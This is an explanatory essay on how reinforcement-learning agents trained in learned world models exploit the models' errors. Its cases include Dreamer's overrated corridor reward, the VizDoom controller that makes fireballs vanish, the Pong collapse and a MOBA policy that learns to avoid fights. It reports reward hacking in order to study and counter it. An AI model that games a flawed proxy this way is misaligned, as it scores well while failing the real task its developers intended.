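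DreamerV3 also trains the critic on recorded rewards, with a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for imagined games. Hafner and colleagues added this for environments where rewards are hard to predict. The actor learns only from imagined games.

### How one overrated reward reaches the actor

Take the faulty corridor predictor again, which outputs 0.5 for the step left from square 4 to square 3 when the true reward is 0. Let γ be 0.9 and λ 0.95, and suppose that the critic is still correct, with values of 2 for square 4 and 1.8 for square 3. Starting on square 3, the actor samples three moves: right, left, right. The predicted rewards are 0, 0.5 and 0, and the λ-returns follow from the last move backwards:

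R₂ = 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

R₁ = 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 1.8 + 0.95 × 1.8) = 2.12

R₀ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 2.12) = 1.90

| Move | Value before the move | Return and advantage, correct rewards | Return and advantage, one reward too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 3 to 4 | 1.8 | 1.48, −0.32 | 1.90, +0.10 |
| Square 4 to 3 | 2 | 1.62, −0.38 | 2.12, +0.12 |
| Square 3 to 4 | 1.8 | 1.8, 0 | 1.8, 0 |

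With correct rewards, this rollout would teach the actor to avoid the step left from square 4. The error reverses the sign of the advantage, so the actor learns to take the step more often. The error also raises the return of the move before it by 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.43. With the real settings, an error shrinks by a factor of 0.997 × 0.95, or 0.947, for each step back. An error on the fifteenth step therefore still adds almost half its size to the return of the first action.

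The critic also learns from these returns, and its value for square 4 rises from 2 towards 2.12. If nothing corrects the predictor, the actor ends up moving back and forth between the two squares, and the critic values them at 2.63 and 2.37 although the true return is 0. With the real discount of 0.997, the critic would value this loop at about 83, because many more repeats of the imaginary reward would count towards the return.

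### Acting, storing and retraining

DreamerV3 plays and trains at the same time. It samples each action from the actor and stores what happens, including the real rewards, in a replay buffer that holds up to 5 million steps. Each training batch takes new sequences first and fills the remaining places with random older ones, so the world model soon trains on new experience.

Real play lowers a reward estimate that is too high, as it did for the planner in the first corridor example. The next imagined games then have lower returns, which changes the actor. If the critic's values are still correct, stepping left has a negative advantage once the predicted reward falls below 0.38, the same threshold as for the planner.

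Correcting the predictor isn't enough if the critic has already learned the error. With critic values of 2.63 and 2.37, a single step left from square 4 still seems to be worth 0.9 × 2.37 = 2.13 at a predicted reward of 0, which is more than the coin. Longer rollouts help because the λ-return drops to about 0.92 over 15 imagined steps of shuttling without reward, and the actor learns to choose the coin.

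MuZero can recover from a reward prediction error sooner than Dreamer, because its next search uses the corrected prediction. Some of the error remains in its policy network, though, which trains on the results of past searches. Dreamer's behaviour changes only after its actor has trained on enough imagined games with corrected rewards.

The two agents also differ in how likely they are to encounter errors in predicted reward. MuZero's search may never try an action with a low prior. DreamerV3 mixes 1% of uniformly random choice into the actor's probabilities, so each of Minecraft's 25 actions has at least a 0.04% chance at every step. Over 15,360 imagined steps, the actor tries even its least favoured action about six times per update, and any overestimated reward for that action affects its training. The same mixture applies in real play, so the agent also tests such an action in the game,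 but only about once in 2,500 moves.

Without new play, the agent gets no such correction. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, describes a later agent in this situation, Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data.

An agent can add lookahead to a trained policy. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) samples five action sequences from a policy, runs each for three steps in the world model, and adjusts the actions by gradient ascent to increase the predicted return. The agent then executes the first action of the best sequence. Each decision needs 15 evaluations of the model, compared with 9,216 for the sampling planner in TD-MPC2, the agent Dream-MPC mainly builds on. Spieler and Behnke report that this can improve considerably on the policy alone across 24 control tasks.

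Gradient ascent also follows errors in the predicted reward, so the method subtracts a penalty where several value networks disagree. The reward predictor is a single network, so the penalty applies to a wrong reward only if the value networks happen to disagree in the same place.

### Rewards of very different sizes

To handle large and small rewards with the same settings, DreamerV3's predictor, like MuZero's, outputs probabilities for a fixed set of possible values, called bins. The bins run from symexp(−20) to symexp(20), where

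symexp(x) = sign(x)(e^|x| − 1)

The bins are close together near 0 and far apart further out, with the outermost at about ±485 million. The predicted reward is the average of the bin values, weighted by their probabilities.

In training, the recorded reward is split between the two nearest bins, an encoding called two-hot. If neighbouring bins were at 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1.7 would become a target of 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the second. The loss compares only probabilities, so a reward of 1,000 doesn't cause larger changes to the weights than a reward of 1. (One sentence in the 2025 paper mentions a squared error on compressed rewards instead, but its description of the reward predictor and its list of changes both specify the bins.)

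The drawback is that tiny probabilities on distant bins can produce large predictions. If the top bin's probability exceeds the bottom bin's by one millionth, that difference adds 485 to the predicted reward. Random initial weights would easily produce imbalances of this size. Hafner and colleagues noticed that untrained reward predictors and critics could predict large rewards and delay the start of learning.

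Dreamer sets the output weights of the reward and value networks to zero at the start. All bins then have the same probability, so the positive and negative ones cancel and the prediction is 0. The stated aim is that the agent "does not hallucinate rewards and values at initialization". Otherwise the actor would spend its first updates pursuing rewards that no game had given. The zero weights prevent this only at the beginning, and the predictor can still make similar errors once it has learned from some games and generalizes to others.

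### Missed rewards and invented rewards

A predictor that starts at 0 may also stay there when it shouldn't. In Minecraft, the agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, and a game can last 36,000 steps. Leaving aside small rewards for health, a predictor that always outputs 0 is right on at least 35,988 of those steps. Its few errors add little to the loss, even though they fall on the only steps that reward progress toward the diamond.

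DreamerV3 learned from these rewards. All ten of its agents found diamonds within 100 million steps, but at the end of training they did so in only 0.4% of games, according to the preprint. *DreamSmooth* (2023) finds that the reward predictors in model-based agents often fail to predict sparse rewards on other tasks, and that training them on rewards smoothed over time helps.

A small calculation suggests why smoothing might work. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 at step 10, but the predictor expects it at step 11. The squared error is 1 for the missing reward plus 1 for the misplaced one, 2 in total, whereas predicting no reward gives an error of only 1. Uncertainty about timing therefore pushes the predictor towards predicting no reward. If the reward is instead spread over three steps as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, a prediction with the same shape but one step late has an error of 0.25, while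 predicting no reward has an error of 0.375, so the late prediction is better.

Smoothing barely changes the return, because the three parts of the reward still add up to 1 and the discount over one step is tiny. It does give small rewards to the steps just before success, so an agent could in principle collect 0.25 in imagination by approaching a goal and turning back. Real attempts that turn back would then be recorded with no reward, which would lower the predicted reward.

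Real play exposes rewards that the predictor has invented, such as the 0.5 in the corridor. The predictor can also miss a real reward, and that error can persist even when the replay buffer contains the reward, if the predictor has failed to fit it. The earlier example was different because the agent had never collected the underrated coin.

When the predictor misses a reward, training the critic on recorded rewards only partly fixes the problem. If an imagined game stops before the missed reward, the critic's value at the end can include that reward, so the actor learns to approach it. Suppose instead that the game includes the step from square 4 onto the coin at square 5, and the predictor outputs 0 for that step. The recorded return from square 4 is 2 and the imagined return is 0. If recorded and imagined visits to square 4 are equally common and have weights of 0.3 and 1, the critic's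 value for that square settles at about 0.46. In imagination, stepping onto the coin then has an advantage of 0 − 0.46 = −0.46, so the actor learns to avoid the step that earns the real reward.

A missed penalty makes a plan look too good, as an invented reward does, and an invented penalty keeps the agent away, as a missed reward does. Pong has both rewards and penalties, since a player gains 1 when its opponent misses the ball and loses 1 when it misses.

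### Weak world models in Atari Pong

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested how good these world models are on their own. They retrained five agents that learn from imagined games, including DreamerV3, with 100,000 steps of real play each. They then froze each agent's final world model and used it to train a new policy from scratch, with the agent's own learning method and without using the real game. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

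A separate experiment extended the original training by 50%, with the world model either still learning or frozen at the end of the normal training budget. With the model frozen, the agent continued to play and to train its policy.

| Agent | Original agent | New policy in the frozen model | Longer training, model still learning | Longer training, model frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 1.0 | −21.0 |
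| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | 20.8 | 11.4 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 21.0 | 8.8 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 14.8 | 18.9 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 20.4 | 20.0 |

All five new policies did far worse than the agents that had produced the models. The same happened across a set of 26 Atari games, where the new DreamerV3 policy scored lower in 23, tied in two and did better in one. (DreamerV3 is hardly a strong agent in Pong with so little play, as it loses most points, so the paper's title fits the other four better.)

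Lu and colleagues had an outside policy, trained in the real game, play inside each frozen model. In DreamerV3's model, the ball disappeared. In other models, the player's paddle vanished or failed to respond, or the ball reversed direction for no reason. When each agent's own policy played, the imagined games looked consistent. Similarly, He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was most accurate for the policy that had supplied its data.

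The longer runs show how much DreamerV3 depends on new data. Its policy scored about −5.5 after the normal amount of training, then fell to the minimum score after further practice in a frozen model. Model exploitation would produce this result, since the policy kept improving against a model whose errors were no longer being corrected with new data.

Results from the other agents make this harder to generalize. DIAMOND and TWISTER also got worse, but Simulus did better with a frozen model than without one. STORM's performance barely dropped when its model was frozen at the end of the normal budget, even though a new policy trained in that frozen model got the minimum score. A policy that already plays well can apparently keep training in a model that is useless for learning the game from scratch. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model mainly supplies extra training data close to what the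 policy already does, but consider their evidence only partial support.

Each agent in the first comparison had a single training run, and the study doesn't measure reward predictions separately from predictions of the game. The results therefore don't show whether the reward predictor failed or gave reasonable answers for impossible situations. For example, if the ball disappears from the predicted screens before it passes the player's paddle, the model may never predict the lost point, even if its reward predictor is perfectly accurate on real screens. A policy that can't return the ball would then look better than it is.

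Lu and colleagues tried to repair the models by adding a loss for reconstructing the few pixels that show the ball. In a further test, where new policies learned from pictures the models generated, DreamerV3's score rose from −19.2 to −13.4 with the extra loss. They had tried three strengths for this loss and kept the one that scored best in the same test, so the optimizer's curse probably accounts for some of the gain. DreamerV3 scored −21 at the other two strengths.

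## Policies that score well in the learned model and badly in the real game

When DreamerV3's policy kept training in a frozen model of Pong, its real score fell, but the experiment did not show which errors the policy had exploited. Researchers watched two other policies inside their models and identified what each gained there. One is a small controller from 2018 that plays a shooting game, and the other is an agent from October 2026 that commands five heroes in a battle game.

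### The monsters that stopped firing

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained an agent to play Take Cover, a scenario in VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent moves left or right to dodge them. A game lasts at most 2,100 steps, about a minute, and the task counts as solved if the agent survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 games.

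One network compresses each screen into a vector of 64 numbers. A recurrent network then uses the current vector, the action and its own memory to predict the next vector and whether the player dies. Both networks learned from 10,000 games of random play. The controller is a linear formula with 1,088 weights that turns the vector and the memory into a move. An evolutionary algorithm tuned these weights entirely inside the predicted game. In each generation it tried 64 sets of weights, played 16 games with each, and used the average survival time to choose the next sets.

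In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that worked only in the simulation. In some games, they kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball began to form, the player could move so that it vanished.

The controller's input included the recurrent network's memory, which serves as the game engine's internal state in the predicted game. Unlike a human player, who sees only the screen, the controller could base its moves on the numbers that determined whether a fireball would appear, and its moves changed those numbers in turn. Ha and Schmidhuber add that a policy of this kind usually reaches states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Random players survived only about 210 steps on average, so the training data probably included few long games.

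### Why a noisier model was harder to cheat

The recurrent network outputs a probability distribution for the next vector, a mixture of five bell curves. Different curves can represent different events, such as a monster that fires and a monster that waits. The simulation draws the next vector from this mixture, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At low temperatures, the simulation almost always takes the most likely outcome. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them over 100 real games. The ± figures give the spread between games.

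| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier public entry | – | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the controller is almost perfect in the model and slightly worse than random play in the real game. It needs no trick to score well in the model, because the simulation never switches to the outcome in which a monster fires, whatever the player does. Nearly every controller survives to the end, so evolution cannot select for dodging, and the controller never learns to avoid the fireballs in the real game.

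At higher temperatures, fireballs appear and move less predictably, and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. A trick that depends on steering the memory into one particular configuration tends to fail when every step adds noise, whereas keeping away from fireballs works in many versions of the game. Noise therefore lowers the score of policies that rely on the trick more than the score of policies that really dodge, so evolution favours dodging.

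At a temperature of 1.15, the predicted game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored better in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the predicted game was too hard to learn from, and the real score fell. The model can't determine the right temperature, which sets the amount of noise in its predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber chose it by testing in the real game, though they trained the controller entirely in the predicted one.

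### An error in predicted death

The reward in Take Cover is 1 for every step the player survives, so the agent did not need a learned reward predictor and had none. The errors were in the predicted next state, where fireballs went missing, and therefore in the predicted time of death. If a fireball that would have killed the player at step 200 vanishes and the predicted game runs to step 2,100, the predicted return is 1,900 too high, even though a reward of 1 is correct for every step on which the player is alive. Dreamer's continuation predictor can cause the same kind of error.

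*AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 retelling of the case, fittingly gives it the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), describes a simulation that ends the game only if the predicted probability of death is above 50%. Ha and Schmidhuber found this more stable than drawing at random, since death is rare on any single step. But this rule may create another loophole. If the model predicts a 40% chance of death on three steps in a row, random draws would end 78% of such games, while the cutoff would end none.

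Ha and Schmidhuber trained their world model only once. For harder tasks, they proposed alternating between real play and retraining, as Dreamer does, with a model that also predicts rewards.

### Short rollouts from real states

Two projects in 2019 used such a loop and kept rollouts short. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe, which trains a policy inside a network that predicts the next screen and the reward. It uses about 100,000 real steps, or two hours of play. In each of 15 rounds, the model trains on the games collected so far, the policy trains in the model, and the newest policy then plays 6,400 more real steps.

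Each SimPLe rollout starts from a randomly chosen recorded state and normally lasts 50 steps. Restarting from a real state discards the errors accumulated during the previous rollout. Rollouts of 25 steps worked about as well, and rollouts of 100 steps were slightly worse. In the game Seaquest, 1,000-step rollouts without random starting states did much worse, but this test changed both the rollout length and the starting states, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

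Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, analysed the choice of length for their own agent, MBPO. It starts many short rollouts from stored real states and trains its policy on the results. They derived a lower bound on the policy's real return, which is the return from the branched rollouts minus a penalty. After combining two of its terms, the penalty is

2r_max [γᵏε_π / (1 − γ)² + kε_m / (1 − γ)]

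Here k is the number of model steps, r_max is the largest possible reward, ε_π measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m measures the model's error for the current policy. Longer rollouts reduce the first term because the new policy controls more of the game, but they increase the second because model errors accumulate.

Going from k to k + 1 steps helps as long as γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 230 steps if ε_m is 0.01, 69 steps if it is 0.05, and 0 if it is 0.1 or more. This rule describes the trade-off but gives no practical guarantee, because even in the best of these cases the penalty is about 660 times r_max, while the return can't exceed 100 times r_max. Under a more cautious version of the bound, which assumes that the model gets worse as fast as the policy changes, the best length is always 0, which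 means not using the model at all.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, MBPO did best when the rollouts grew from 1 to 15 steps during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively.

MBPO's model predicts both rewards and states, and errors in either could have inflated a policy's returns in the model. But the Hopper policy's returns in the model closely matched its real returns, and across the other tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. Janner and colleagues conclude that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the model rollouts are short enough. They also credit their ensemble of seven models, one of which is picked at random for each prediction, with helping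 to prevent exploitation.

Policies trained on short rollouts can miss later rewards. From square 2 of the corridor, a rollout of one or two steps can reach only the near coin, so a policy trained on such rollouts alone would take that coin, even though a better one appears on the third step. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that branched rollouts greatly reduce the error in predicted return, but also that, taken to the extreme, they produce a policy that ignores future rewards.

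SimPLe adds a value estimate at the end of each rollout, as Dreamer does. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), a successor to MBPO, estimates where the model is reliable and adapts its rollouts accordingly.

### Learning a battle game in long imagined episodes

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, instead trained a policy on imagined episodes of 1,400 ticks, the game's time steps. The game is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) in which two teams of five heroes fight over three lanes, and a team wins by destroying the other side's main building. Towers and waves of minor soldiers bring the total to 206 units, and a game can last 6,000 ticks. One policy controls all five heroes on its side, and the opponent is a trained network that comes with the game.

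The world model works with the units' positions, health and other variables instead of screen images. It learns movement, fighting, experience points, deaths and the fall of towers, while hand-written rules supply events such as the arrival of new soldiers. The policy's reward uses the same terms as the game's own reward, with different weights, plus 100 for a win and minus 100 for a loss. Inside the model, these rewards depend on predicted events, so an error in predicted experience points causes an error in reward.

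The model overpredicted how much experience heroes would gain. Heroes can collect experience in relative safety, so the policy could get a high imagined return by gathering it. Kieto halved the weight of experience in the reward. This compensated for the known bias but did not make the model more accurate. If the model later became accurate, the halved weight would make the policy undervalue experience.

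The table gives the share of real games that the policy won at successive stages of the project, always playing the side called radiant.

| Stage | Real games won |
|---|---|
| Game's own reward, short imagined episodes | 0% |
| Long episodes and a reward for winning | 1.3% |
| More machines training the policy | 5.7% |
| Experience reward halved, other reward terms adjusted | 33.7% |
| World model keeps training on the policy's new games | 53.0% |
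| Penalty for leaving the best policy, no penalty for deaths | 70.2% |

The stages are separate experiments of different lengths, and some changed several things at once, so the differences between them only roughly measure each change's effect. The final figure combines 600 games on starting seeds that Kieto had not used for any decision. The policy won no games on the dire side, but neither did the opponent when it played itself. The opponent won all 300 of its games against itself from the radiant side, so the trained policy is still the weaker player.

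### Repairing the model where the policy goes

The world model first learned from games played by other policies, including the built-in opponent. On games like those, it predicted about the right number of fallen towers, but on the final policy's games it predicted 1.79 times as many as actually fell. A policy rewarded for destroying towers was therefore training in a simulated game where towers fell too easily. After 200 simulated ticks, the model's estimates of the heroes' and towers' health were also worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

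Kieto set up a continuous loop in which the newest policy plays real games and the world model takes a quarter of each training batch from the latest hundred games. About every seven minutes, the policy's training switches to an updated model. On games that neither the original nor the retrained model had trained on, the retrained model predicted 1.16 times the real number of fallen towers. The average error in a hero's position after 200 ticks fell from 22.8 map squares to 9.7.

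Kieto measured the effect of this repair by freezing the old and retrained models and training policies in each with the same method, starting from a policy that won 53% of its games. After 40 updates, policies trained in the old model won 49.0% of their games, and those trained in the retrained model won 58.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 3.5 to 14.7 percentage points. This is the cleanest comparison in the study, although it is based on two training runs per model.

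Retraining on new data did not fix every error in the model, which still predicted only 17% as many stuns (attacks that briefly disable a hero) as the real games contained. Heroes in the model also died less than half as often as they should have. The policy rarely set up kills with stuns and lost 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. Kieto infers that a policy learns only the parts of a game that its model predicts accurately. The evidence for this is a correlation, and the policy already played in much the same style before the loop began.

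### The collapse and the anchor

Before Kieto added the penalty in the last row of the table, two runs of the loop rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games and then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. This happened repeatedly, and the runs needed nine restarts in total. One run used a sixth of the other's learning rate but collapsed after about as many updates.

The policy was learning to avoid fights. Its real kills and deaths both fell, and games ran to the time limit, which counts as not winning. Kieto attributes this to a penalty for deaths combined with too much predicted experience, which made avoiding fights score well in the model. During the collapse, imagined reward correlated with real wins at only 0.23, compared with 0.84 for real kills. These figures come from a single run, but they suggest that a developer watching only the imagined score would have had little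 warning.

The remedy was to add a term to the policy's training loss:

0.3 × Σₐ π*(a) ln[π*(a) / π(a)]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. π is the current policy and π*, the anchor, is the policy with the best record in real games. If the anchor chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that changes them to 0.5 and 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.11, and one that reverses them gets 0.53. The penalty is largest when the policy abandons something that the anchor often does, so it probably penalized giving up fights heavily.

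A new policy replaces the anchor if it does as well as the anchor in a first test and then, in 300 new games on each side, wins at least nine more than the anchor on the radiant side. With this rule and no penalty for deaths, the run needed no restarts. The anchor changed four times in 69 updates, and the win rate rose from 53% to 70%. In a separate test with one run for each change, removing the penalty delayed the collapse by about ten updates, while using an anchor prevented it.

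### Horizon, fresh data and optimization pressure

Long horizons alone did not ruin these policies. The VizDoom controller trained on games of up to 2,100 steps and still played well in the real game when the model was noisy enough. In the MOBA, the first real wins came only with longer episodes and a reward for winning. DreamerV3's policy collapsed in Pong despite short rollouts. Such rollouts don't remove an error that the policy can exploit within a few steps or through the value function.

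The MOBA runs without an anchor collapsed even though the world model kept training on the policy's newest games. With an anchor and a frozen old model, the policy didn't collapse, but it didn't improve either. The anchor seems to have kept the policy from exploiting the model's errors faster than new data could correct them.

Retraining also depends on the policy reaching states that expose the model's errors. Kaiser and colleagues describe failed runs of Freeway, a game where a chicken crosses a road, in which the chicken disappeared from the predicted screen if it moved too far up. In one run, the final policy moved the chicken to the second lane and kept it there until a car hit it. They suspect that the policy had stopped exploring too early, so the model never received the data that would have corrected it.

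A little optimization is enough to find an error that is easy to reach. Evolution found the vanishing fireballs with 1,088 weights and no information beyond the survival time. Noise counters this by lowering the predicted return of fragile tricks, and the anchor does so by limiting how far the policy can move to reach them.

Choosing between policies by their real results adds a milder version of the same problem. One MOBA policy won 45% of the games that Kieto used to pick it but 34% of the games set aside for the final test, as the optimizer's curse would predict. The final policy, chosen using more games, dropped from 74% to 70%.

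## Shooter: what reward to predict for states that cannot occur

Real play can correct an invented reward like the one in the corridor. But a flawed world model can also produce states that never occur in the real game, so the agent can't visit them to check its predicted rewards. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) examines what a reward predictor should output for such states. In one of its examples, the agent plans badly with an exactly correct reward function but well with a specially trained predictor.

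### A broken explosion

Shooter is a simplified video game in which the agent moves a spaceship left and right along the bottom of the screen and fires bullets up at three targets. Each shot gives a reward of −1. A hit gives 10, or 20 if the bullet strikes the bullseye in the middle. The target then explodes, and the picture of the explosion shows how much reward the agent has received.

Talvitie's model predicts the next screen one pixel at a time, using the current values in a block 7 pixels wide and 5 high around each pixel. When a bullet is right below a target, some of the target's pixels are too far away for their blocks to include the bullet, so the model can't predict those pixels correctly and produces a broken explosion that never appears in the real game.

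No amount of recorded data can determine the reward for this image, because every recorded screen is a real one. The rules of the game don't determine it either, since a reward function could be correct on every reachable screen and give the broken explosion 20, 0 or −1,000. For planning, the useful prediction is 20, because the bullet has hit a bullseye. But that holds only for this model, since a model with a different flaw might draw the same image after a miss.

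Predicting the wrong reward for an impossible state can make a good policy look bad. Suppose the bullet needs six steps to reach the bullseye. With γ = 0.9, the shot is worth −1 + 0.9⁶ × 20, or about 9.6. A hand-written rule that rewards only a proper explosion gives the broken one 0, so inside the model the same shot is worth −1 and a planner has no reason to fire. The VizDoom error had the opposite effect, since the missing fireballs made a bad policy look good. Real play doesn't fix the problem here. If the agent fires anyway and collects 20, it learns what the real explosion is worth, but its next imagined shot still ends in a broken one.

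### Two bounds on the value error

To rate an action, Talvitie's planner takes the action in the model, continues with random moves up to a total of T steps, adds up the discounted predicted rewards, and averages over many rollouts. Let ε be the average gap between the model's value for this random play and its true value. The loss from following the planner, compared with any other policy, is at most 4ε/(1 − γ) plus a term for the planner's own limitations. With γ = 0.9 the factor is 40, so the guarantee is loose, but it gives a reason to make ε small.

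The usual kind of bound on ε adds reward error and dynamics error:

ε ≤ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ E|R(s, a) − R̂(s, a)| + 2M Σₜ γᵗ E[1 − P̂(s′ | z, a)]

Here s is the real state at step t, z is the model's state at the same step, s′ is the true next state, P̂ is the probability that the model gives it, and M is the largest possible reward. The first sum measures the reward predictor's error on real states. The second adds up to 2M whenever the model misses the true next state, regardless of the reward the agent would have predicted. The most common version of the bound tests the dynamics model only on real states and is looser still. Keeping the two sums separate matches common practice, in which developers train the reward predictor and the dynamics model separately.

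Talvitie's bound has a single sum:

ε ≤ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ E|R(s, a) − R̂(z, a)|

The right-hand side is the hallucinated reward error. We can measure it by running the real game and the model from the same state with the same actions, and comparing the reward the game gives at each step with the reward predicted for the model's state at that step. The model's state doesn't have to match the game's state at that step.

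This bound is never looser than the usual one, and it is much tighter if the predictor gives sensible rewards in wrong states. Where the model's state equals the real one, the difference in reward is the ordinary reward error, which the usual bound also counts. Where the states differ, the difference in reward is at most M, while the usual bound adds 2M. Suppose a bullet hits a bullseye on the third step and the model gets only that screen wrong. With M = 20, the usual bound adds 2 × 0.81 × 20 = 32.4. The hallucinated reward error is 0 if the predictor outputs 20 for the broken explosion and 16.2 if it outputs 0.

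Both formulas assume that the environment is deterministic and that the rollout's actions are blind, meaning that they don't depend on the current state. Talvitie's *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows why with a coin flip. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0. A perfect model flips its own coin, which disagrees with the real one half the time, so its hallucinated reward error is 0.5. A policy that reacts to the state can cause the same error even in a deterministic environment. If it picks a side at random and then leaves the coin alone, it may pick heads in the game and tails in the model.

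Talvitie argues that these assumptions are less restrictive than they look. Most planners of this type use random rollouts, which are blind, and Atari games are deterministic, though they often seem random to players.

### Pairing imagined screens with real rewards

The training method follows from the bound. It extends the 2016 paper's Hallucinated DAgger-MC algorithm, which took the reward function as given.

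In each round, the agent collects starting points, partly from its own play and partly from a supplied set of states that a good policy would visit. From each one, it runs the same random actions in the real game and in the model. At every step it stores the imagined screen, the action, and the reward the real game gave. Ordinary training would store the real screen instead. If the model draws a broken explosion on a step where the real game gives a reward of 20, the predictor learns to output 20 for that broken explosion. The dynamics model likewise learns to predict the next real screen from an imagined one. The planner then uses the updated model and predictor to collect data for the next round.

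The method needs a game that the agent can reset to chosen states, which rules out many real tasks. Talvitie proves that the policies become good on average even if no accurate dynamics model is available, provided that the starting points cover the states a good policy visits, the planner's error is small, and some available predictor can fit the imagined screens. The proof doesn't guarantee that the method finds the best combination of model and predictor, because the dynamics model is trained without regard to reward.

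It also requires a separate dynamics model for each step of a rollout. The experiments used one model for all steps and trained it on only the first step or two of each rollout. Talvitie had found in 2016 that a single model trained on its own 15-step rollouts got worse with more training, even though it could have represented the dynamics perfectly. Some training pairs matched an imagined screen whose targets had vanished with a real screen that still had them. The model learned from these pairs that targets can appear out of nowhere, so it generated worse screens in the next round. The reward predictor's output doesn't affect later screens, so the predictor could train on whole rollouts.

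### Three versions of the game

To choose each move, the planner ran 50 random rollouts of depth 20 per action, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each round added 500 training rollouts. Talvitie then scored the new policy on one 30-step episode and averaged the scores over 50 trials.

The experiments compared three sources of reward. One was the exact reward function, which checks the three target positions for proper explosions. The other two were learned predictors, one trained on real screens and the other on imagined ones. Both were linear formulas over 3×3 patterns of pixels, which can represent the correct rewards perfectly. The table describes Talvitie's learning curves in words, for the agents whose dynamics model also trained on imagined screens.

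| Version of Shooter | Exact reward function | Predictor trained on real screens | Predictor trained on imagined screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 block, so the model can be perfect | Slightly worse than planning with a perfect model | Better than the exact function | Close to planning with a perfect model |
| Bullseyes move from side to side | Fairly good | Better than the exact function | Best of the three |
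| 7×5 block, explosions come out broken | Fails | Poor | Close to planning with a perfect model |

When the dynamics model was trained only on real screens, the agent did as well as one planning with a perfect model in the first version and failed in the other two. With moving bullseyes, that agent at least did better than random play when its reward predictor was trained on imagined screens.

In the first row, the exact function surprisingly did worse than a predictor learned from the same kind of screens the function was written for. The exact function needs a particular arrangement of pixels, which slightly faulty rollouts often fail to produce, while the learned predictor gave partial reward for arrangements that were close. Talvitie calls this a coincidence, because ordinary training does not determine what the predictor outputs for impossible screens. In the third version, this partial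 reward was no longer enough.

The evidence comes from one small game, and Talvitie picked the best of five learning rates separately for each approach, although the ranking reportedly held across a wide range of rates. The model's flaw also made rewards easier to predict, since a broken explosion still looked different from a miss. If the model produced the same screen after hits and misses, the predictor could only learn an average of the two rewards.

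### Fitting the predictor to the model's mistakes

A reward predictor can be useful because developers fit it to the errors of one model. The predictor that outputs 20 for a broken explosion might lead to bad plans when paired with a different dynamics model, and it may need retraining whenever its own model changes. In that case, the predictor's accuracy on real states is a poor test of how well an agent will plan.

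MuZero's unrolled loss also fits predicted rewards to states that the model itself has produced, but it trains the dynamics too, whereas Talvitie's dynamics model has its own target. The bound has no term for dynamics error, so Talvitie saw that dynamics could be trained for reward prediction, and that dynamics quite unlike the game's might predict rewards best. Talvitie names two 2017 architectures, the Predictron and Value Prediction Networks, as attempts to train dynamics this way. Dreamer is closer to ordinary training, because its reward predictor learns on latent states computed from real observations.

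Talvitie also warned that reward sequences may be much harder to learn than screens when rewards are rare. Later tests of DreamerV3 support this. In RoboDesk, a set of simulated desk tasks, *DreamSmooth* found that the reward predictor didn't reliably detect completion of the second task, and the policy stayed stuck after the first.

### Later support and counterexamples

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, give cleaner evidence that wrong states need not hurt performance. In their small grid world, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and the state also includes irrelevant details such as a colour and a wandering object. They added noise to a perfect model. With noise on the irrelevant details, the agent succeeded 97% of the time, the same as without noise. With almost the same total error but most of the noise on the positions, the key and the door,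 it succeeded 37% of the time.

Their planner used the exact reward function without the trouble seen in Shooter, probably because it rounded predicted positions to the nearest square before looking up their value, so an impossible position of 3.3 counted as 3. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) makes a related assumption in its bound, that similar latent states get similar predicted rewards. The exact reward function in Shooter violates this assumption, since a few wrong pixels change the reward from 20 to 0.

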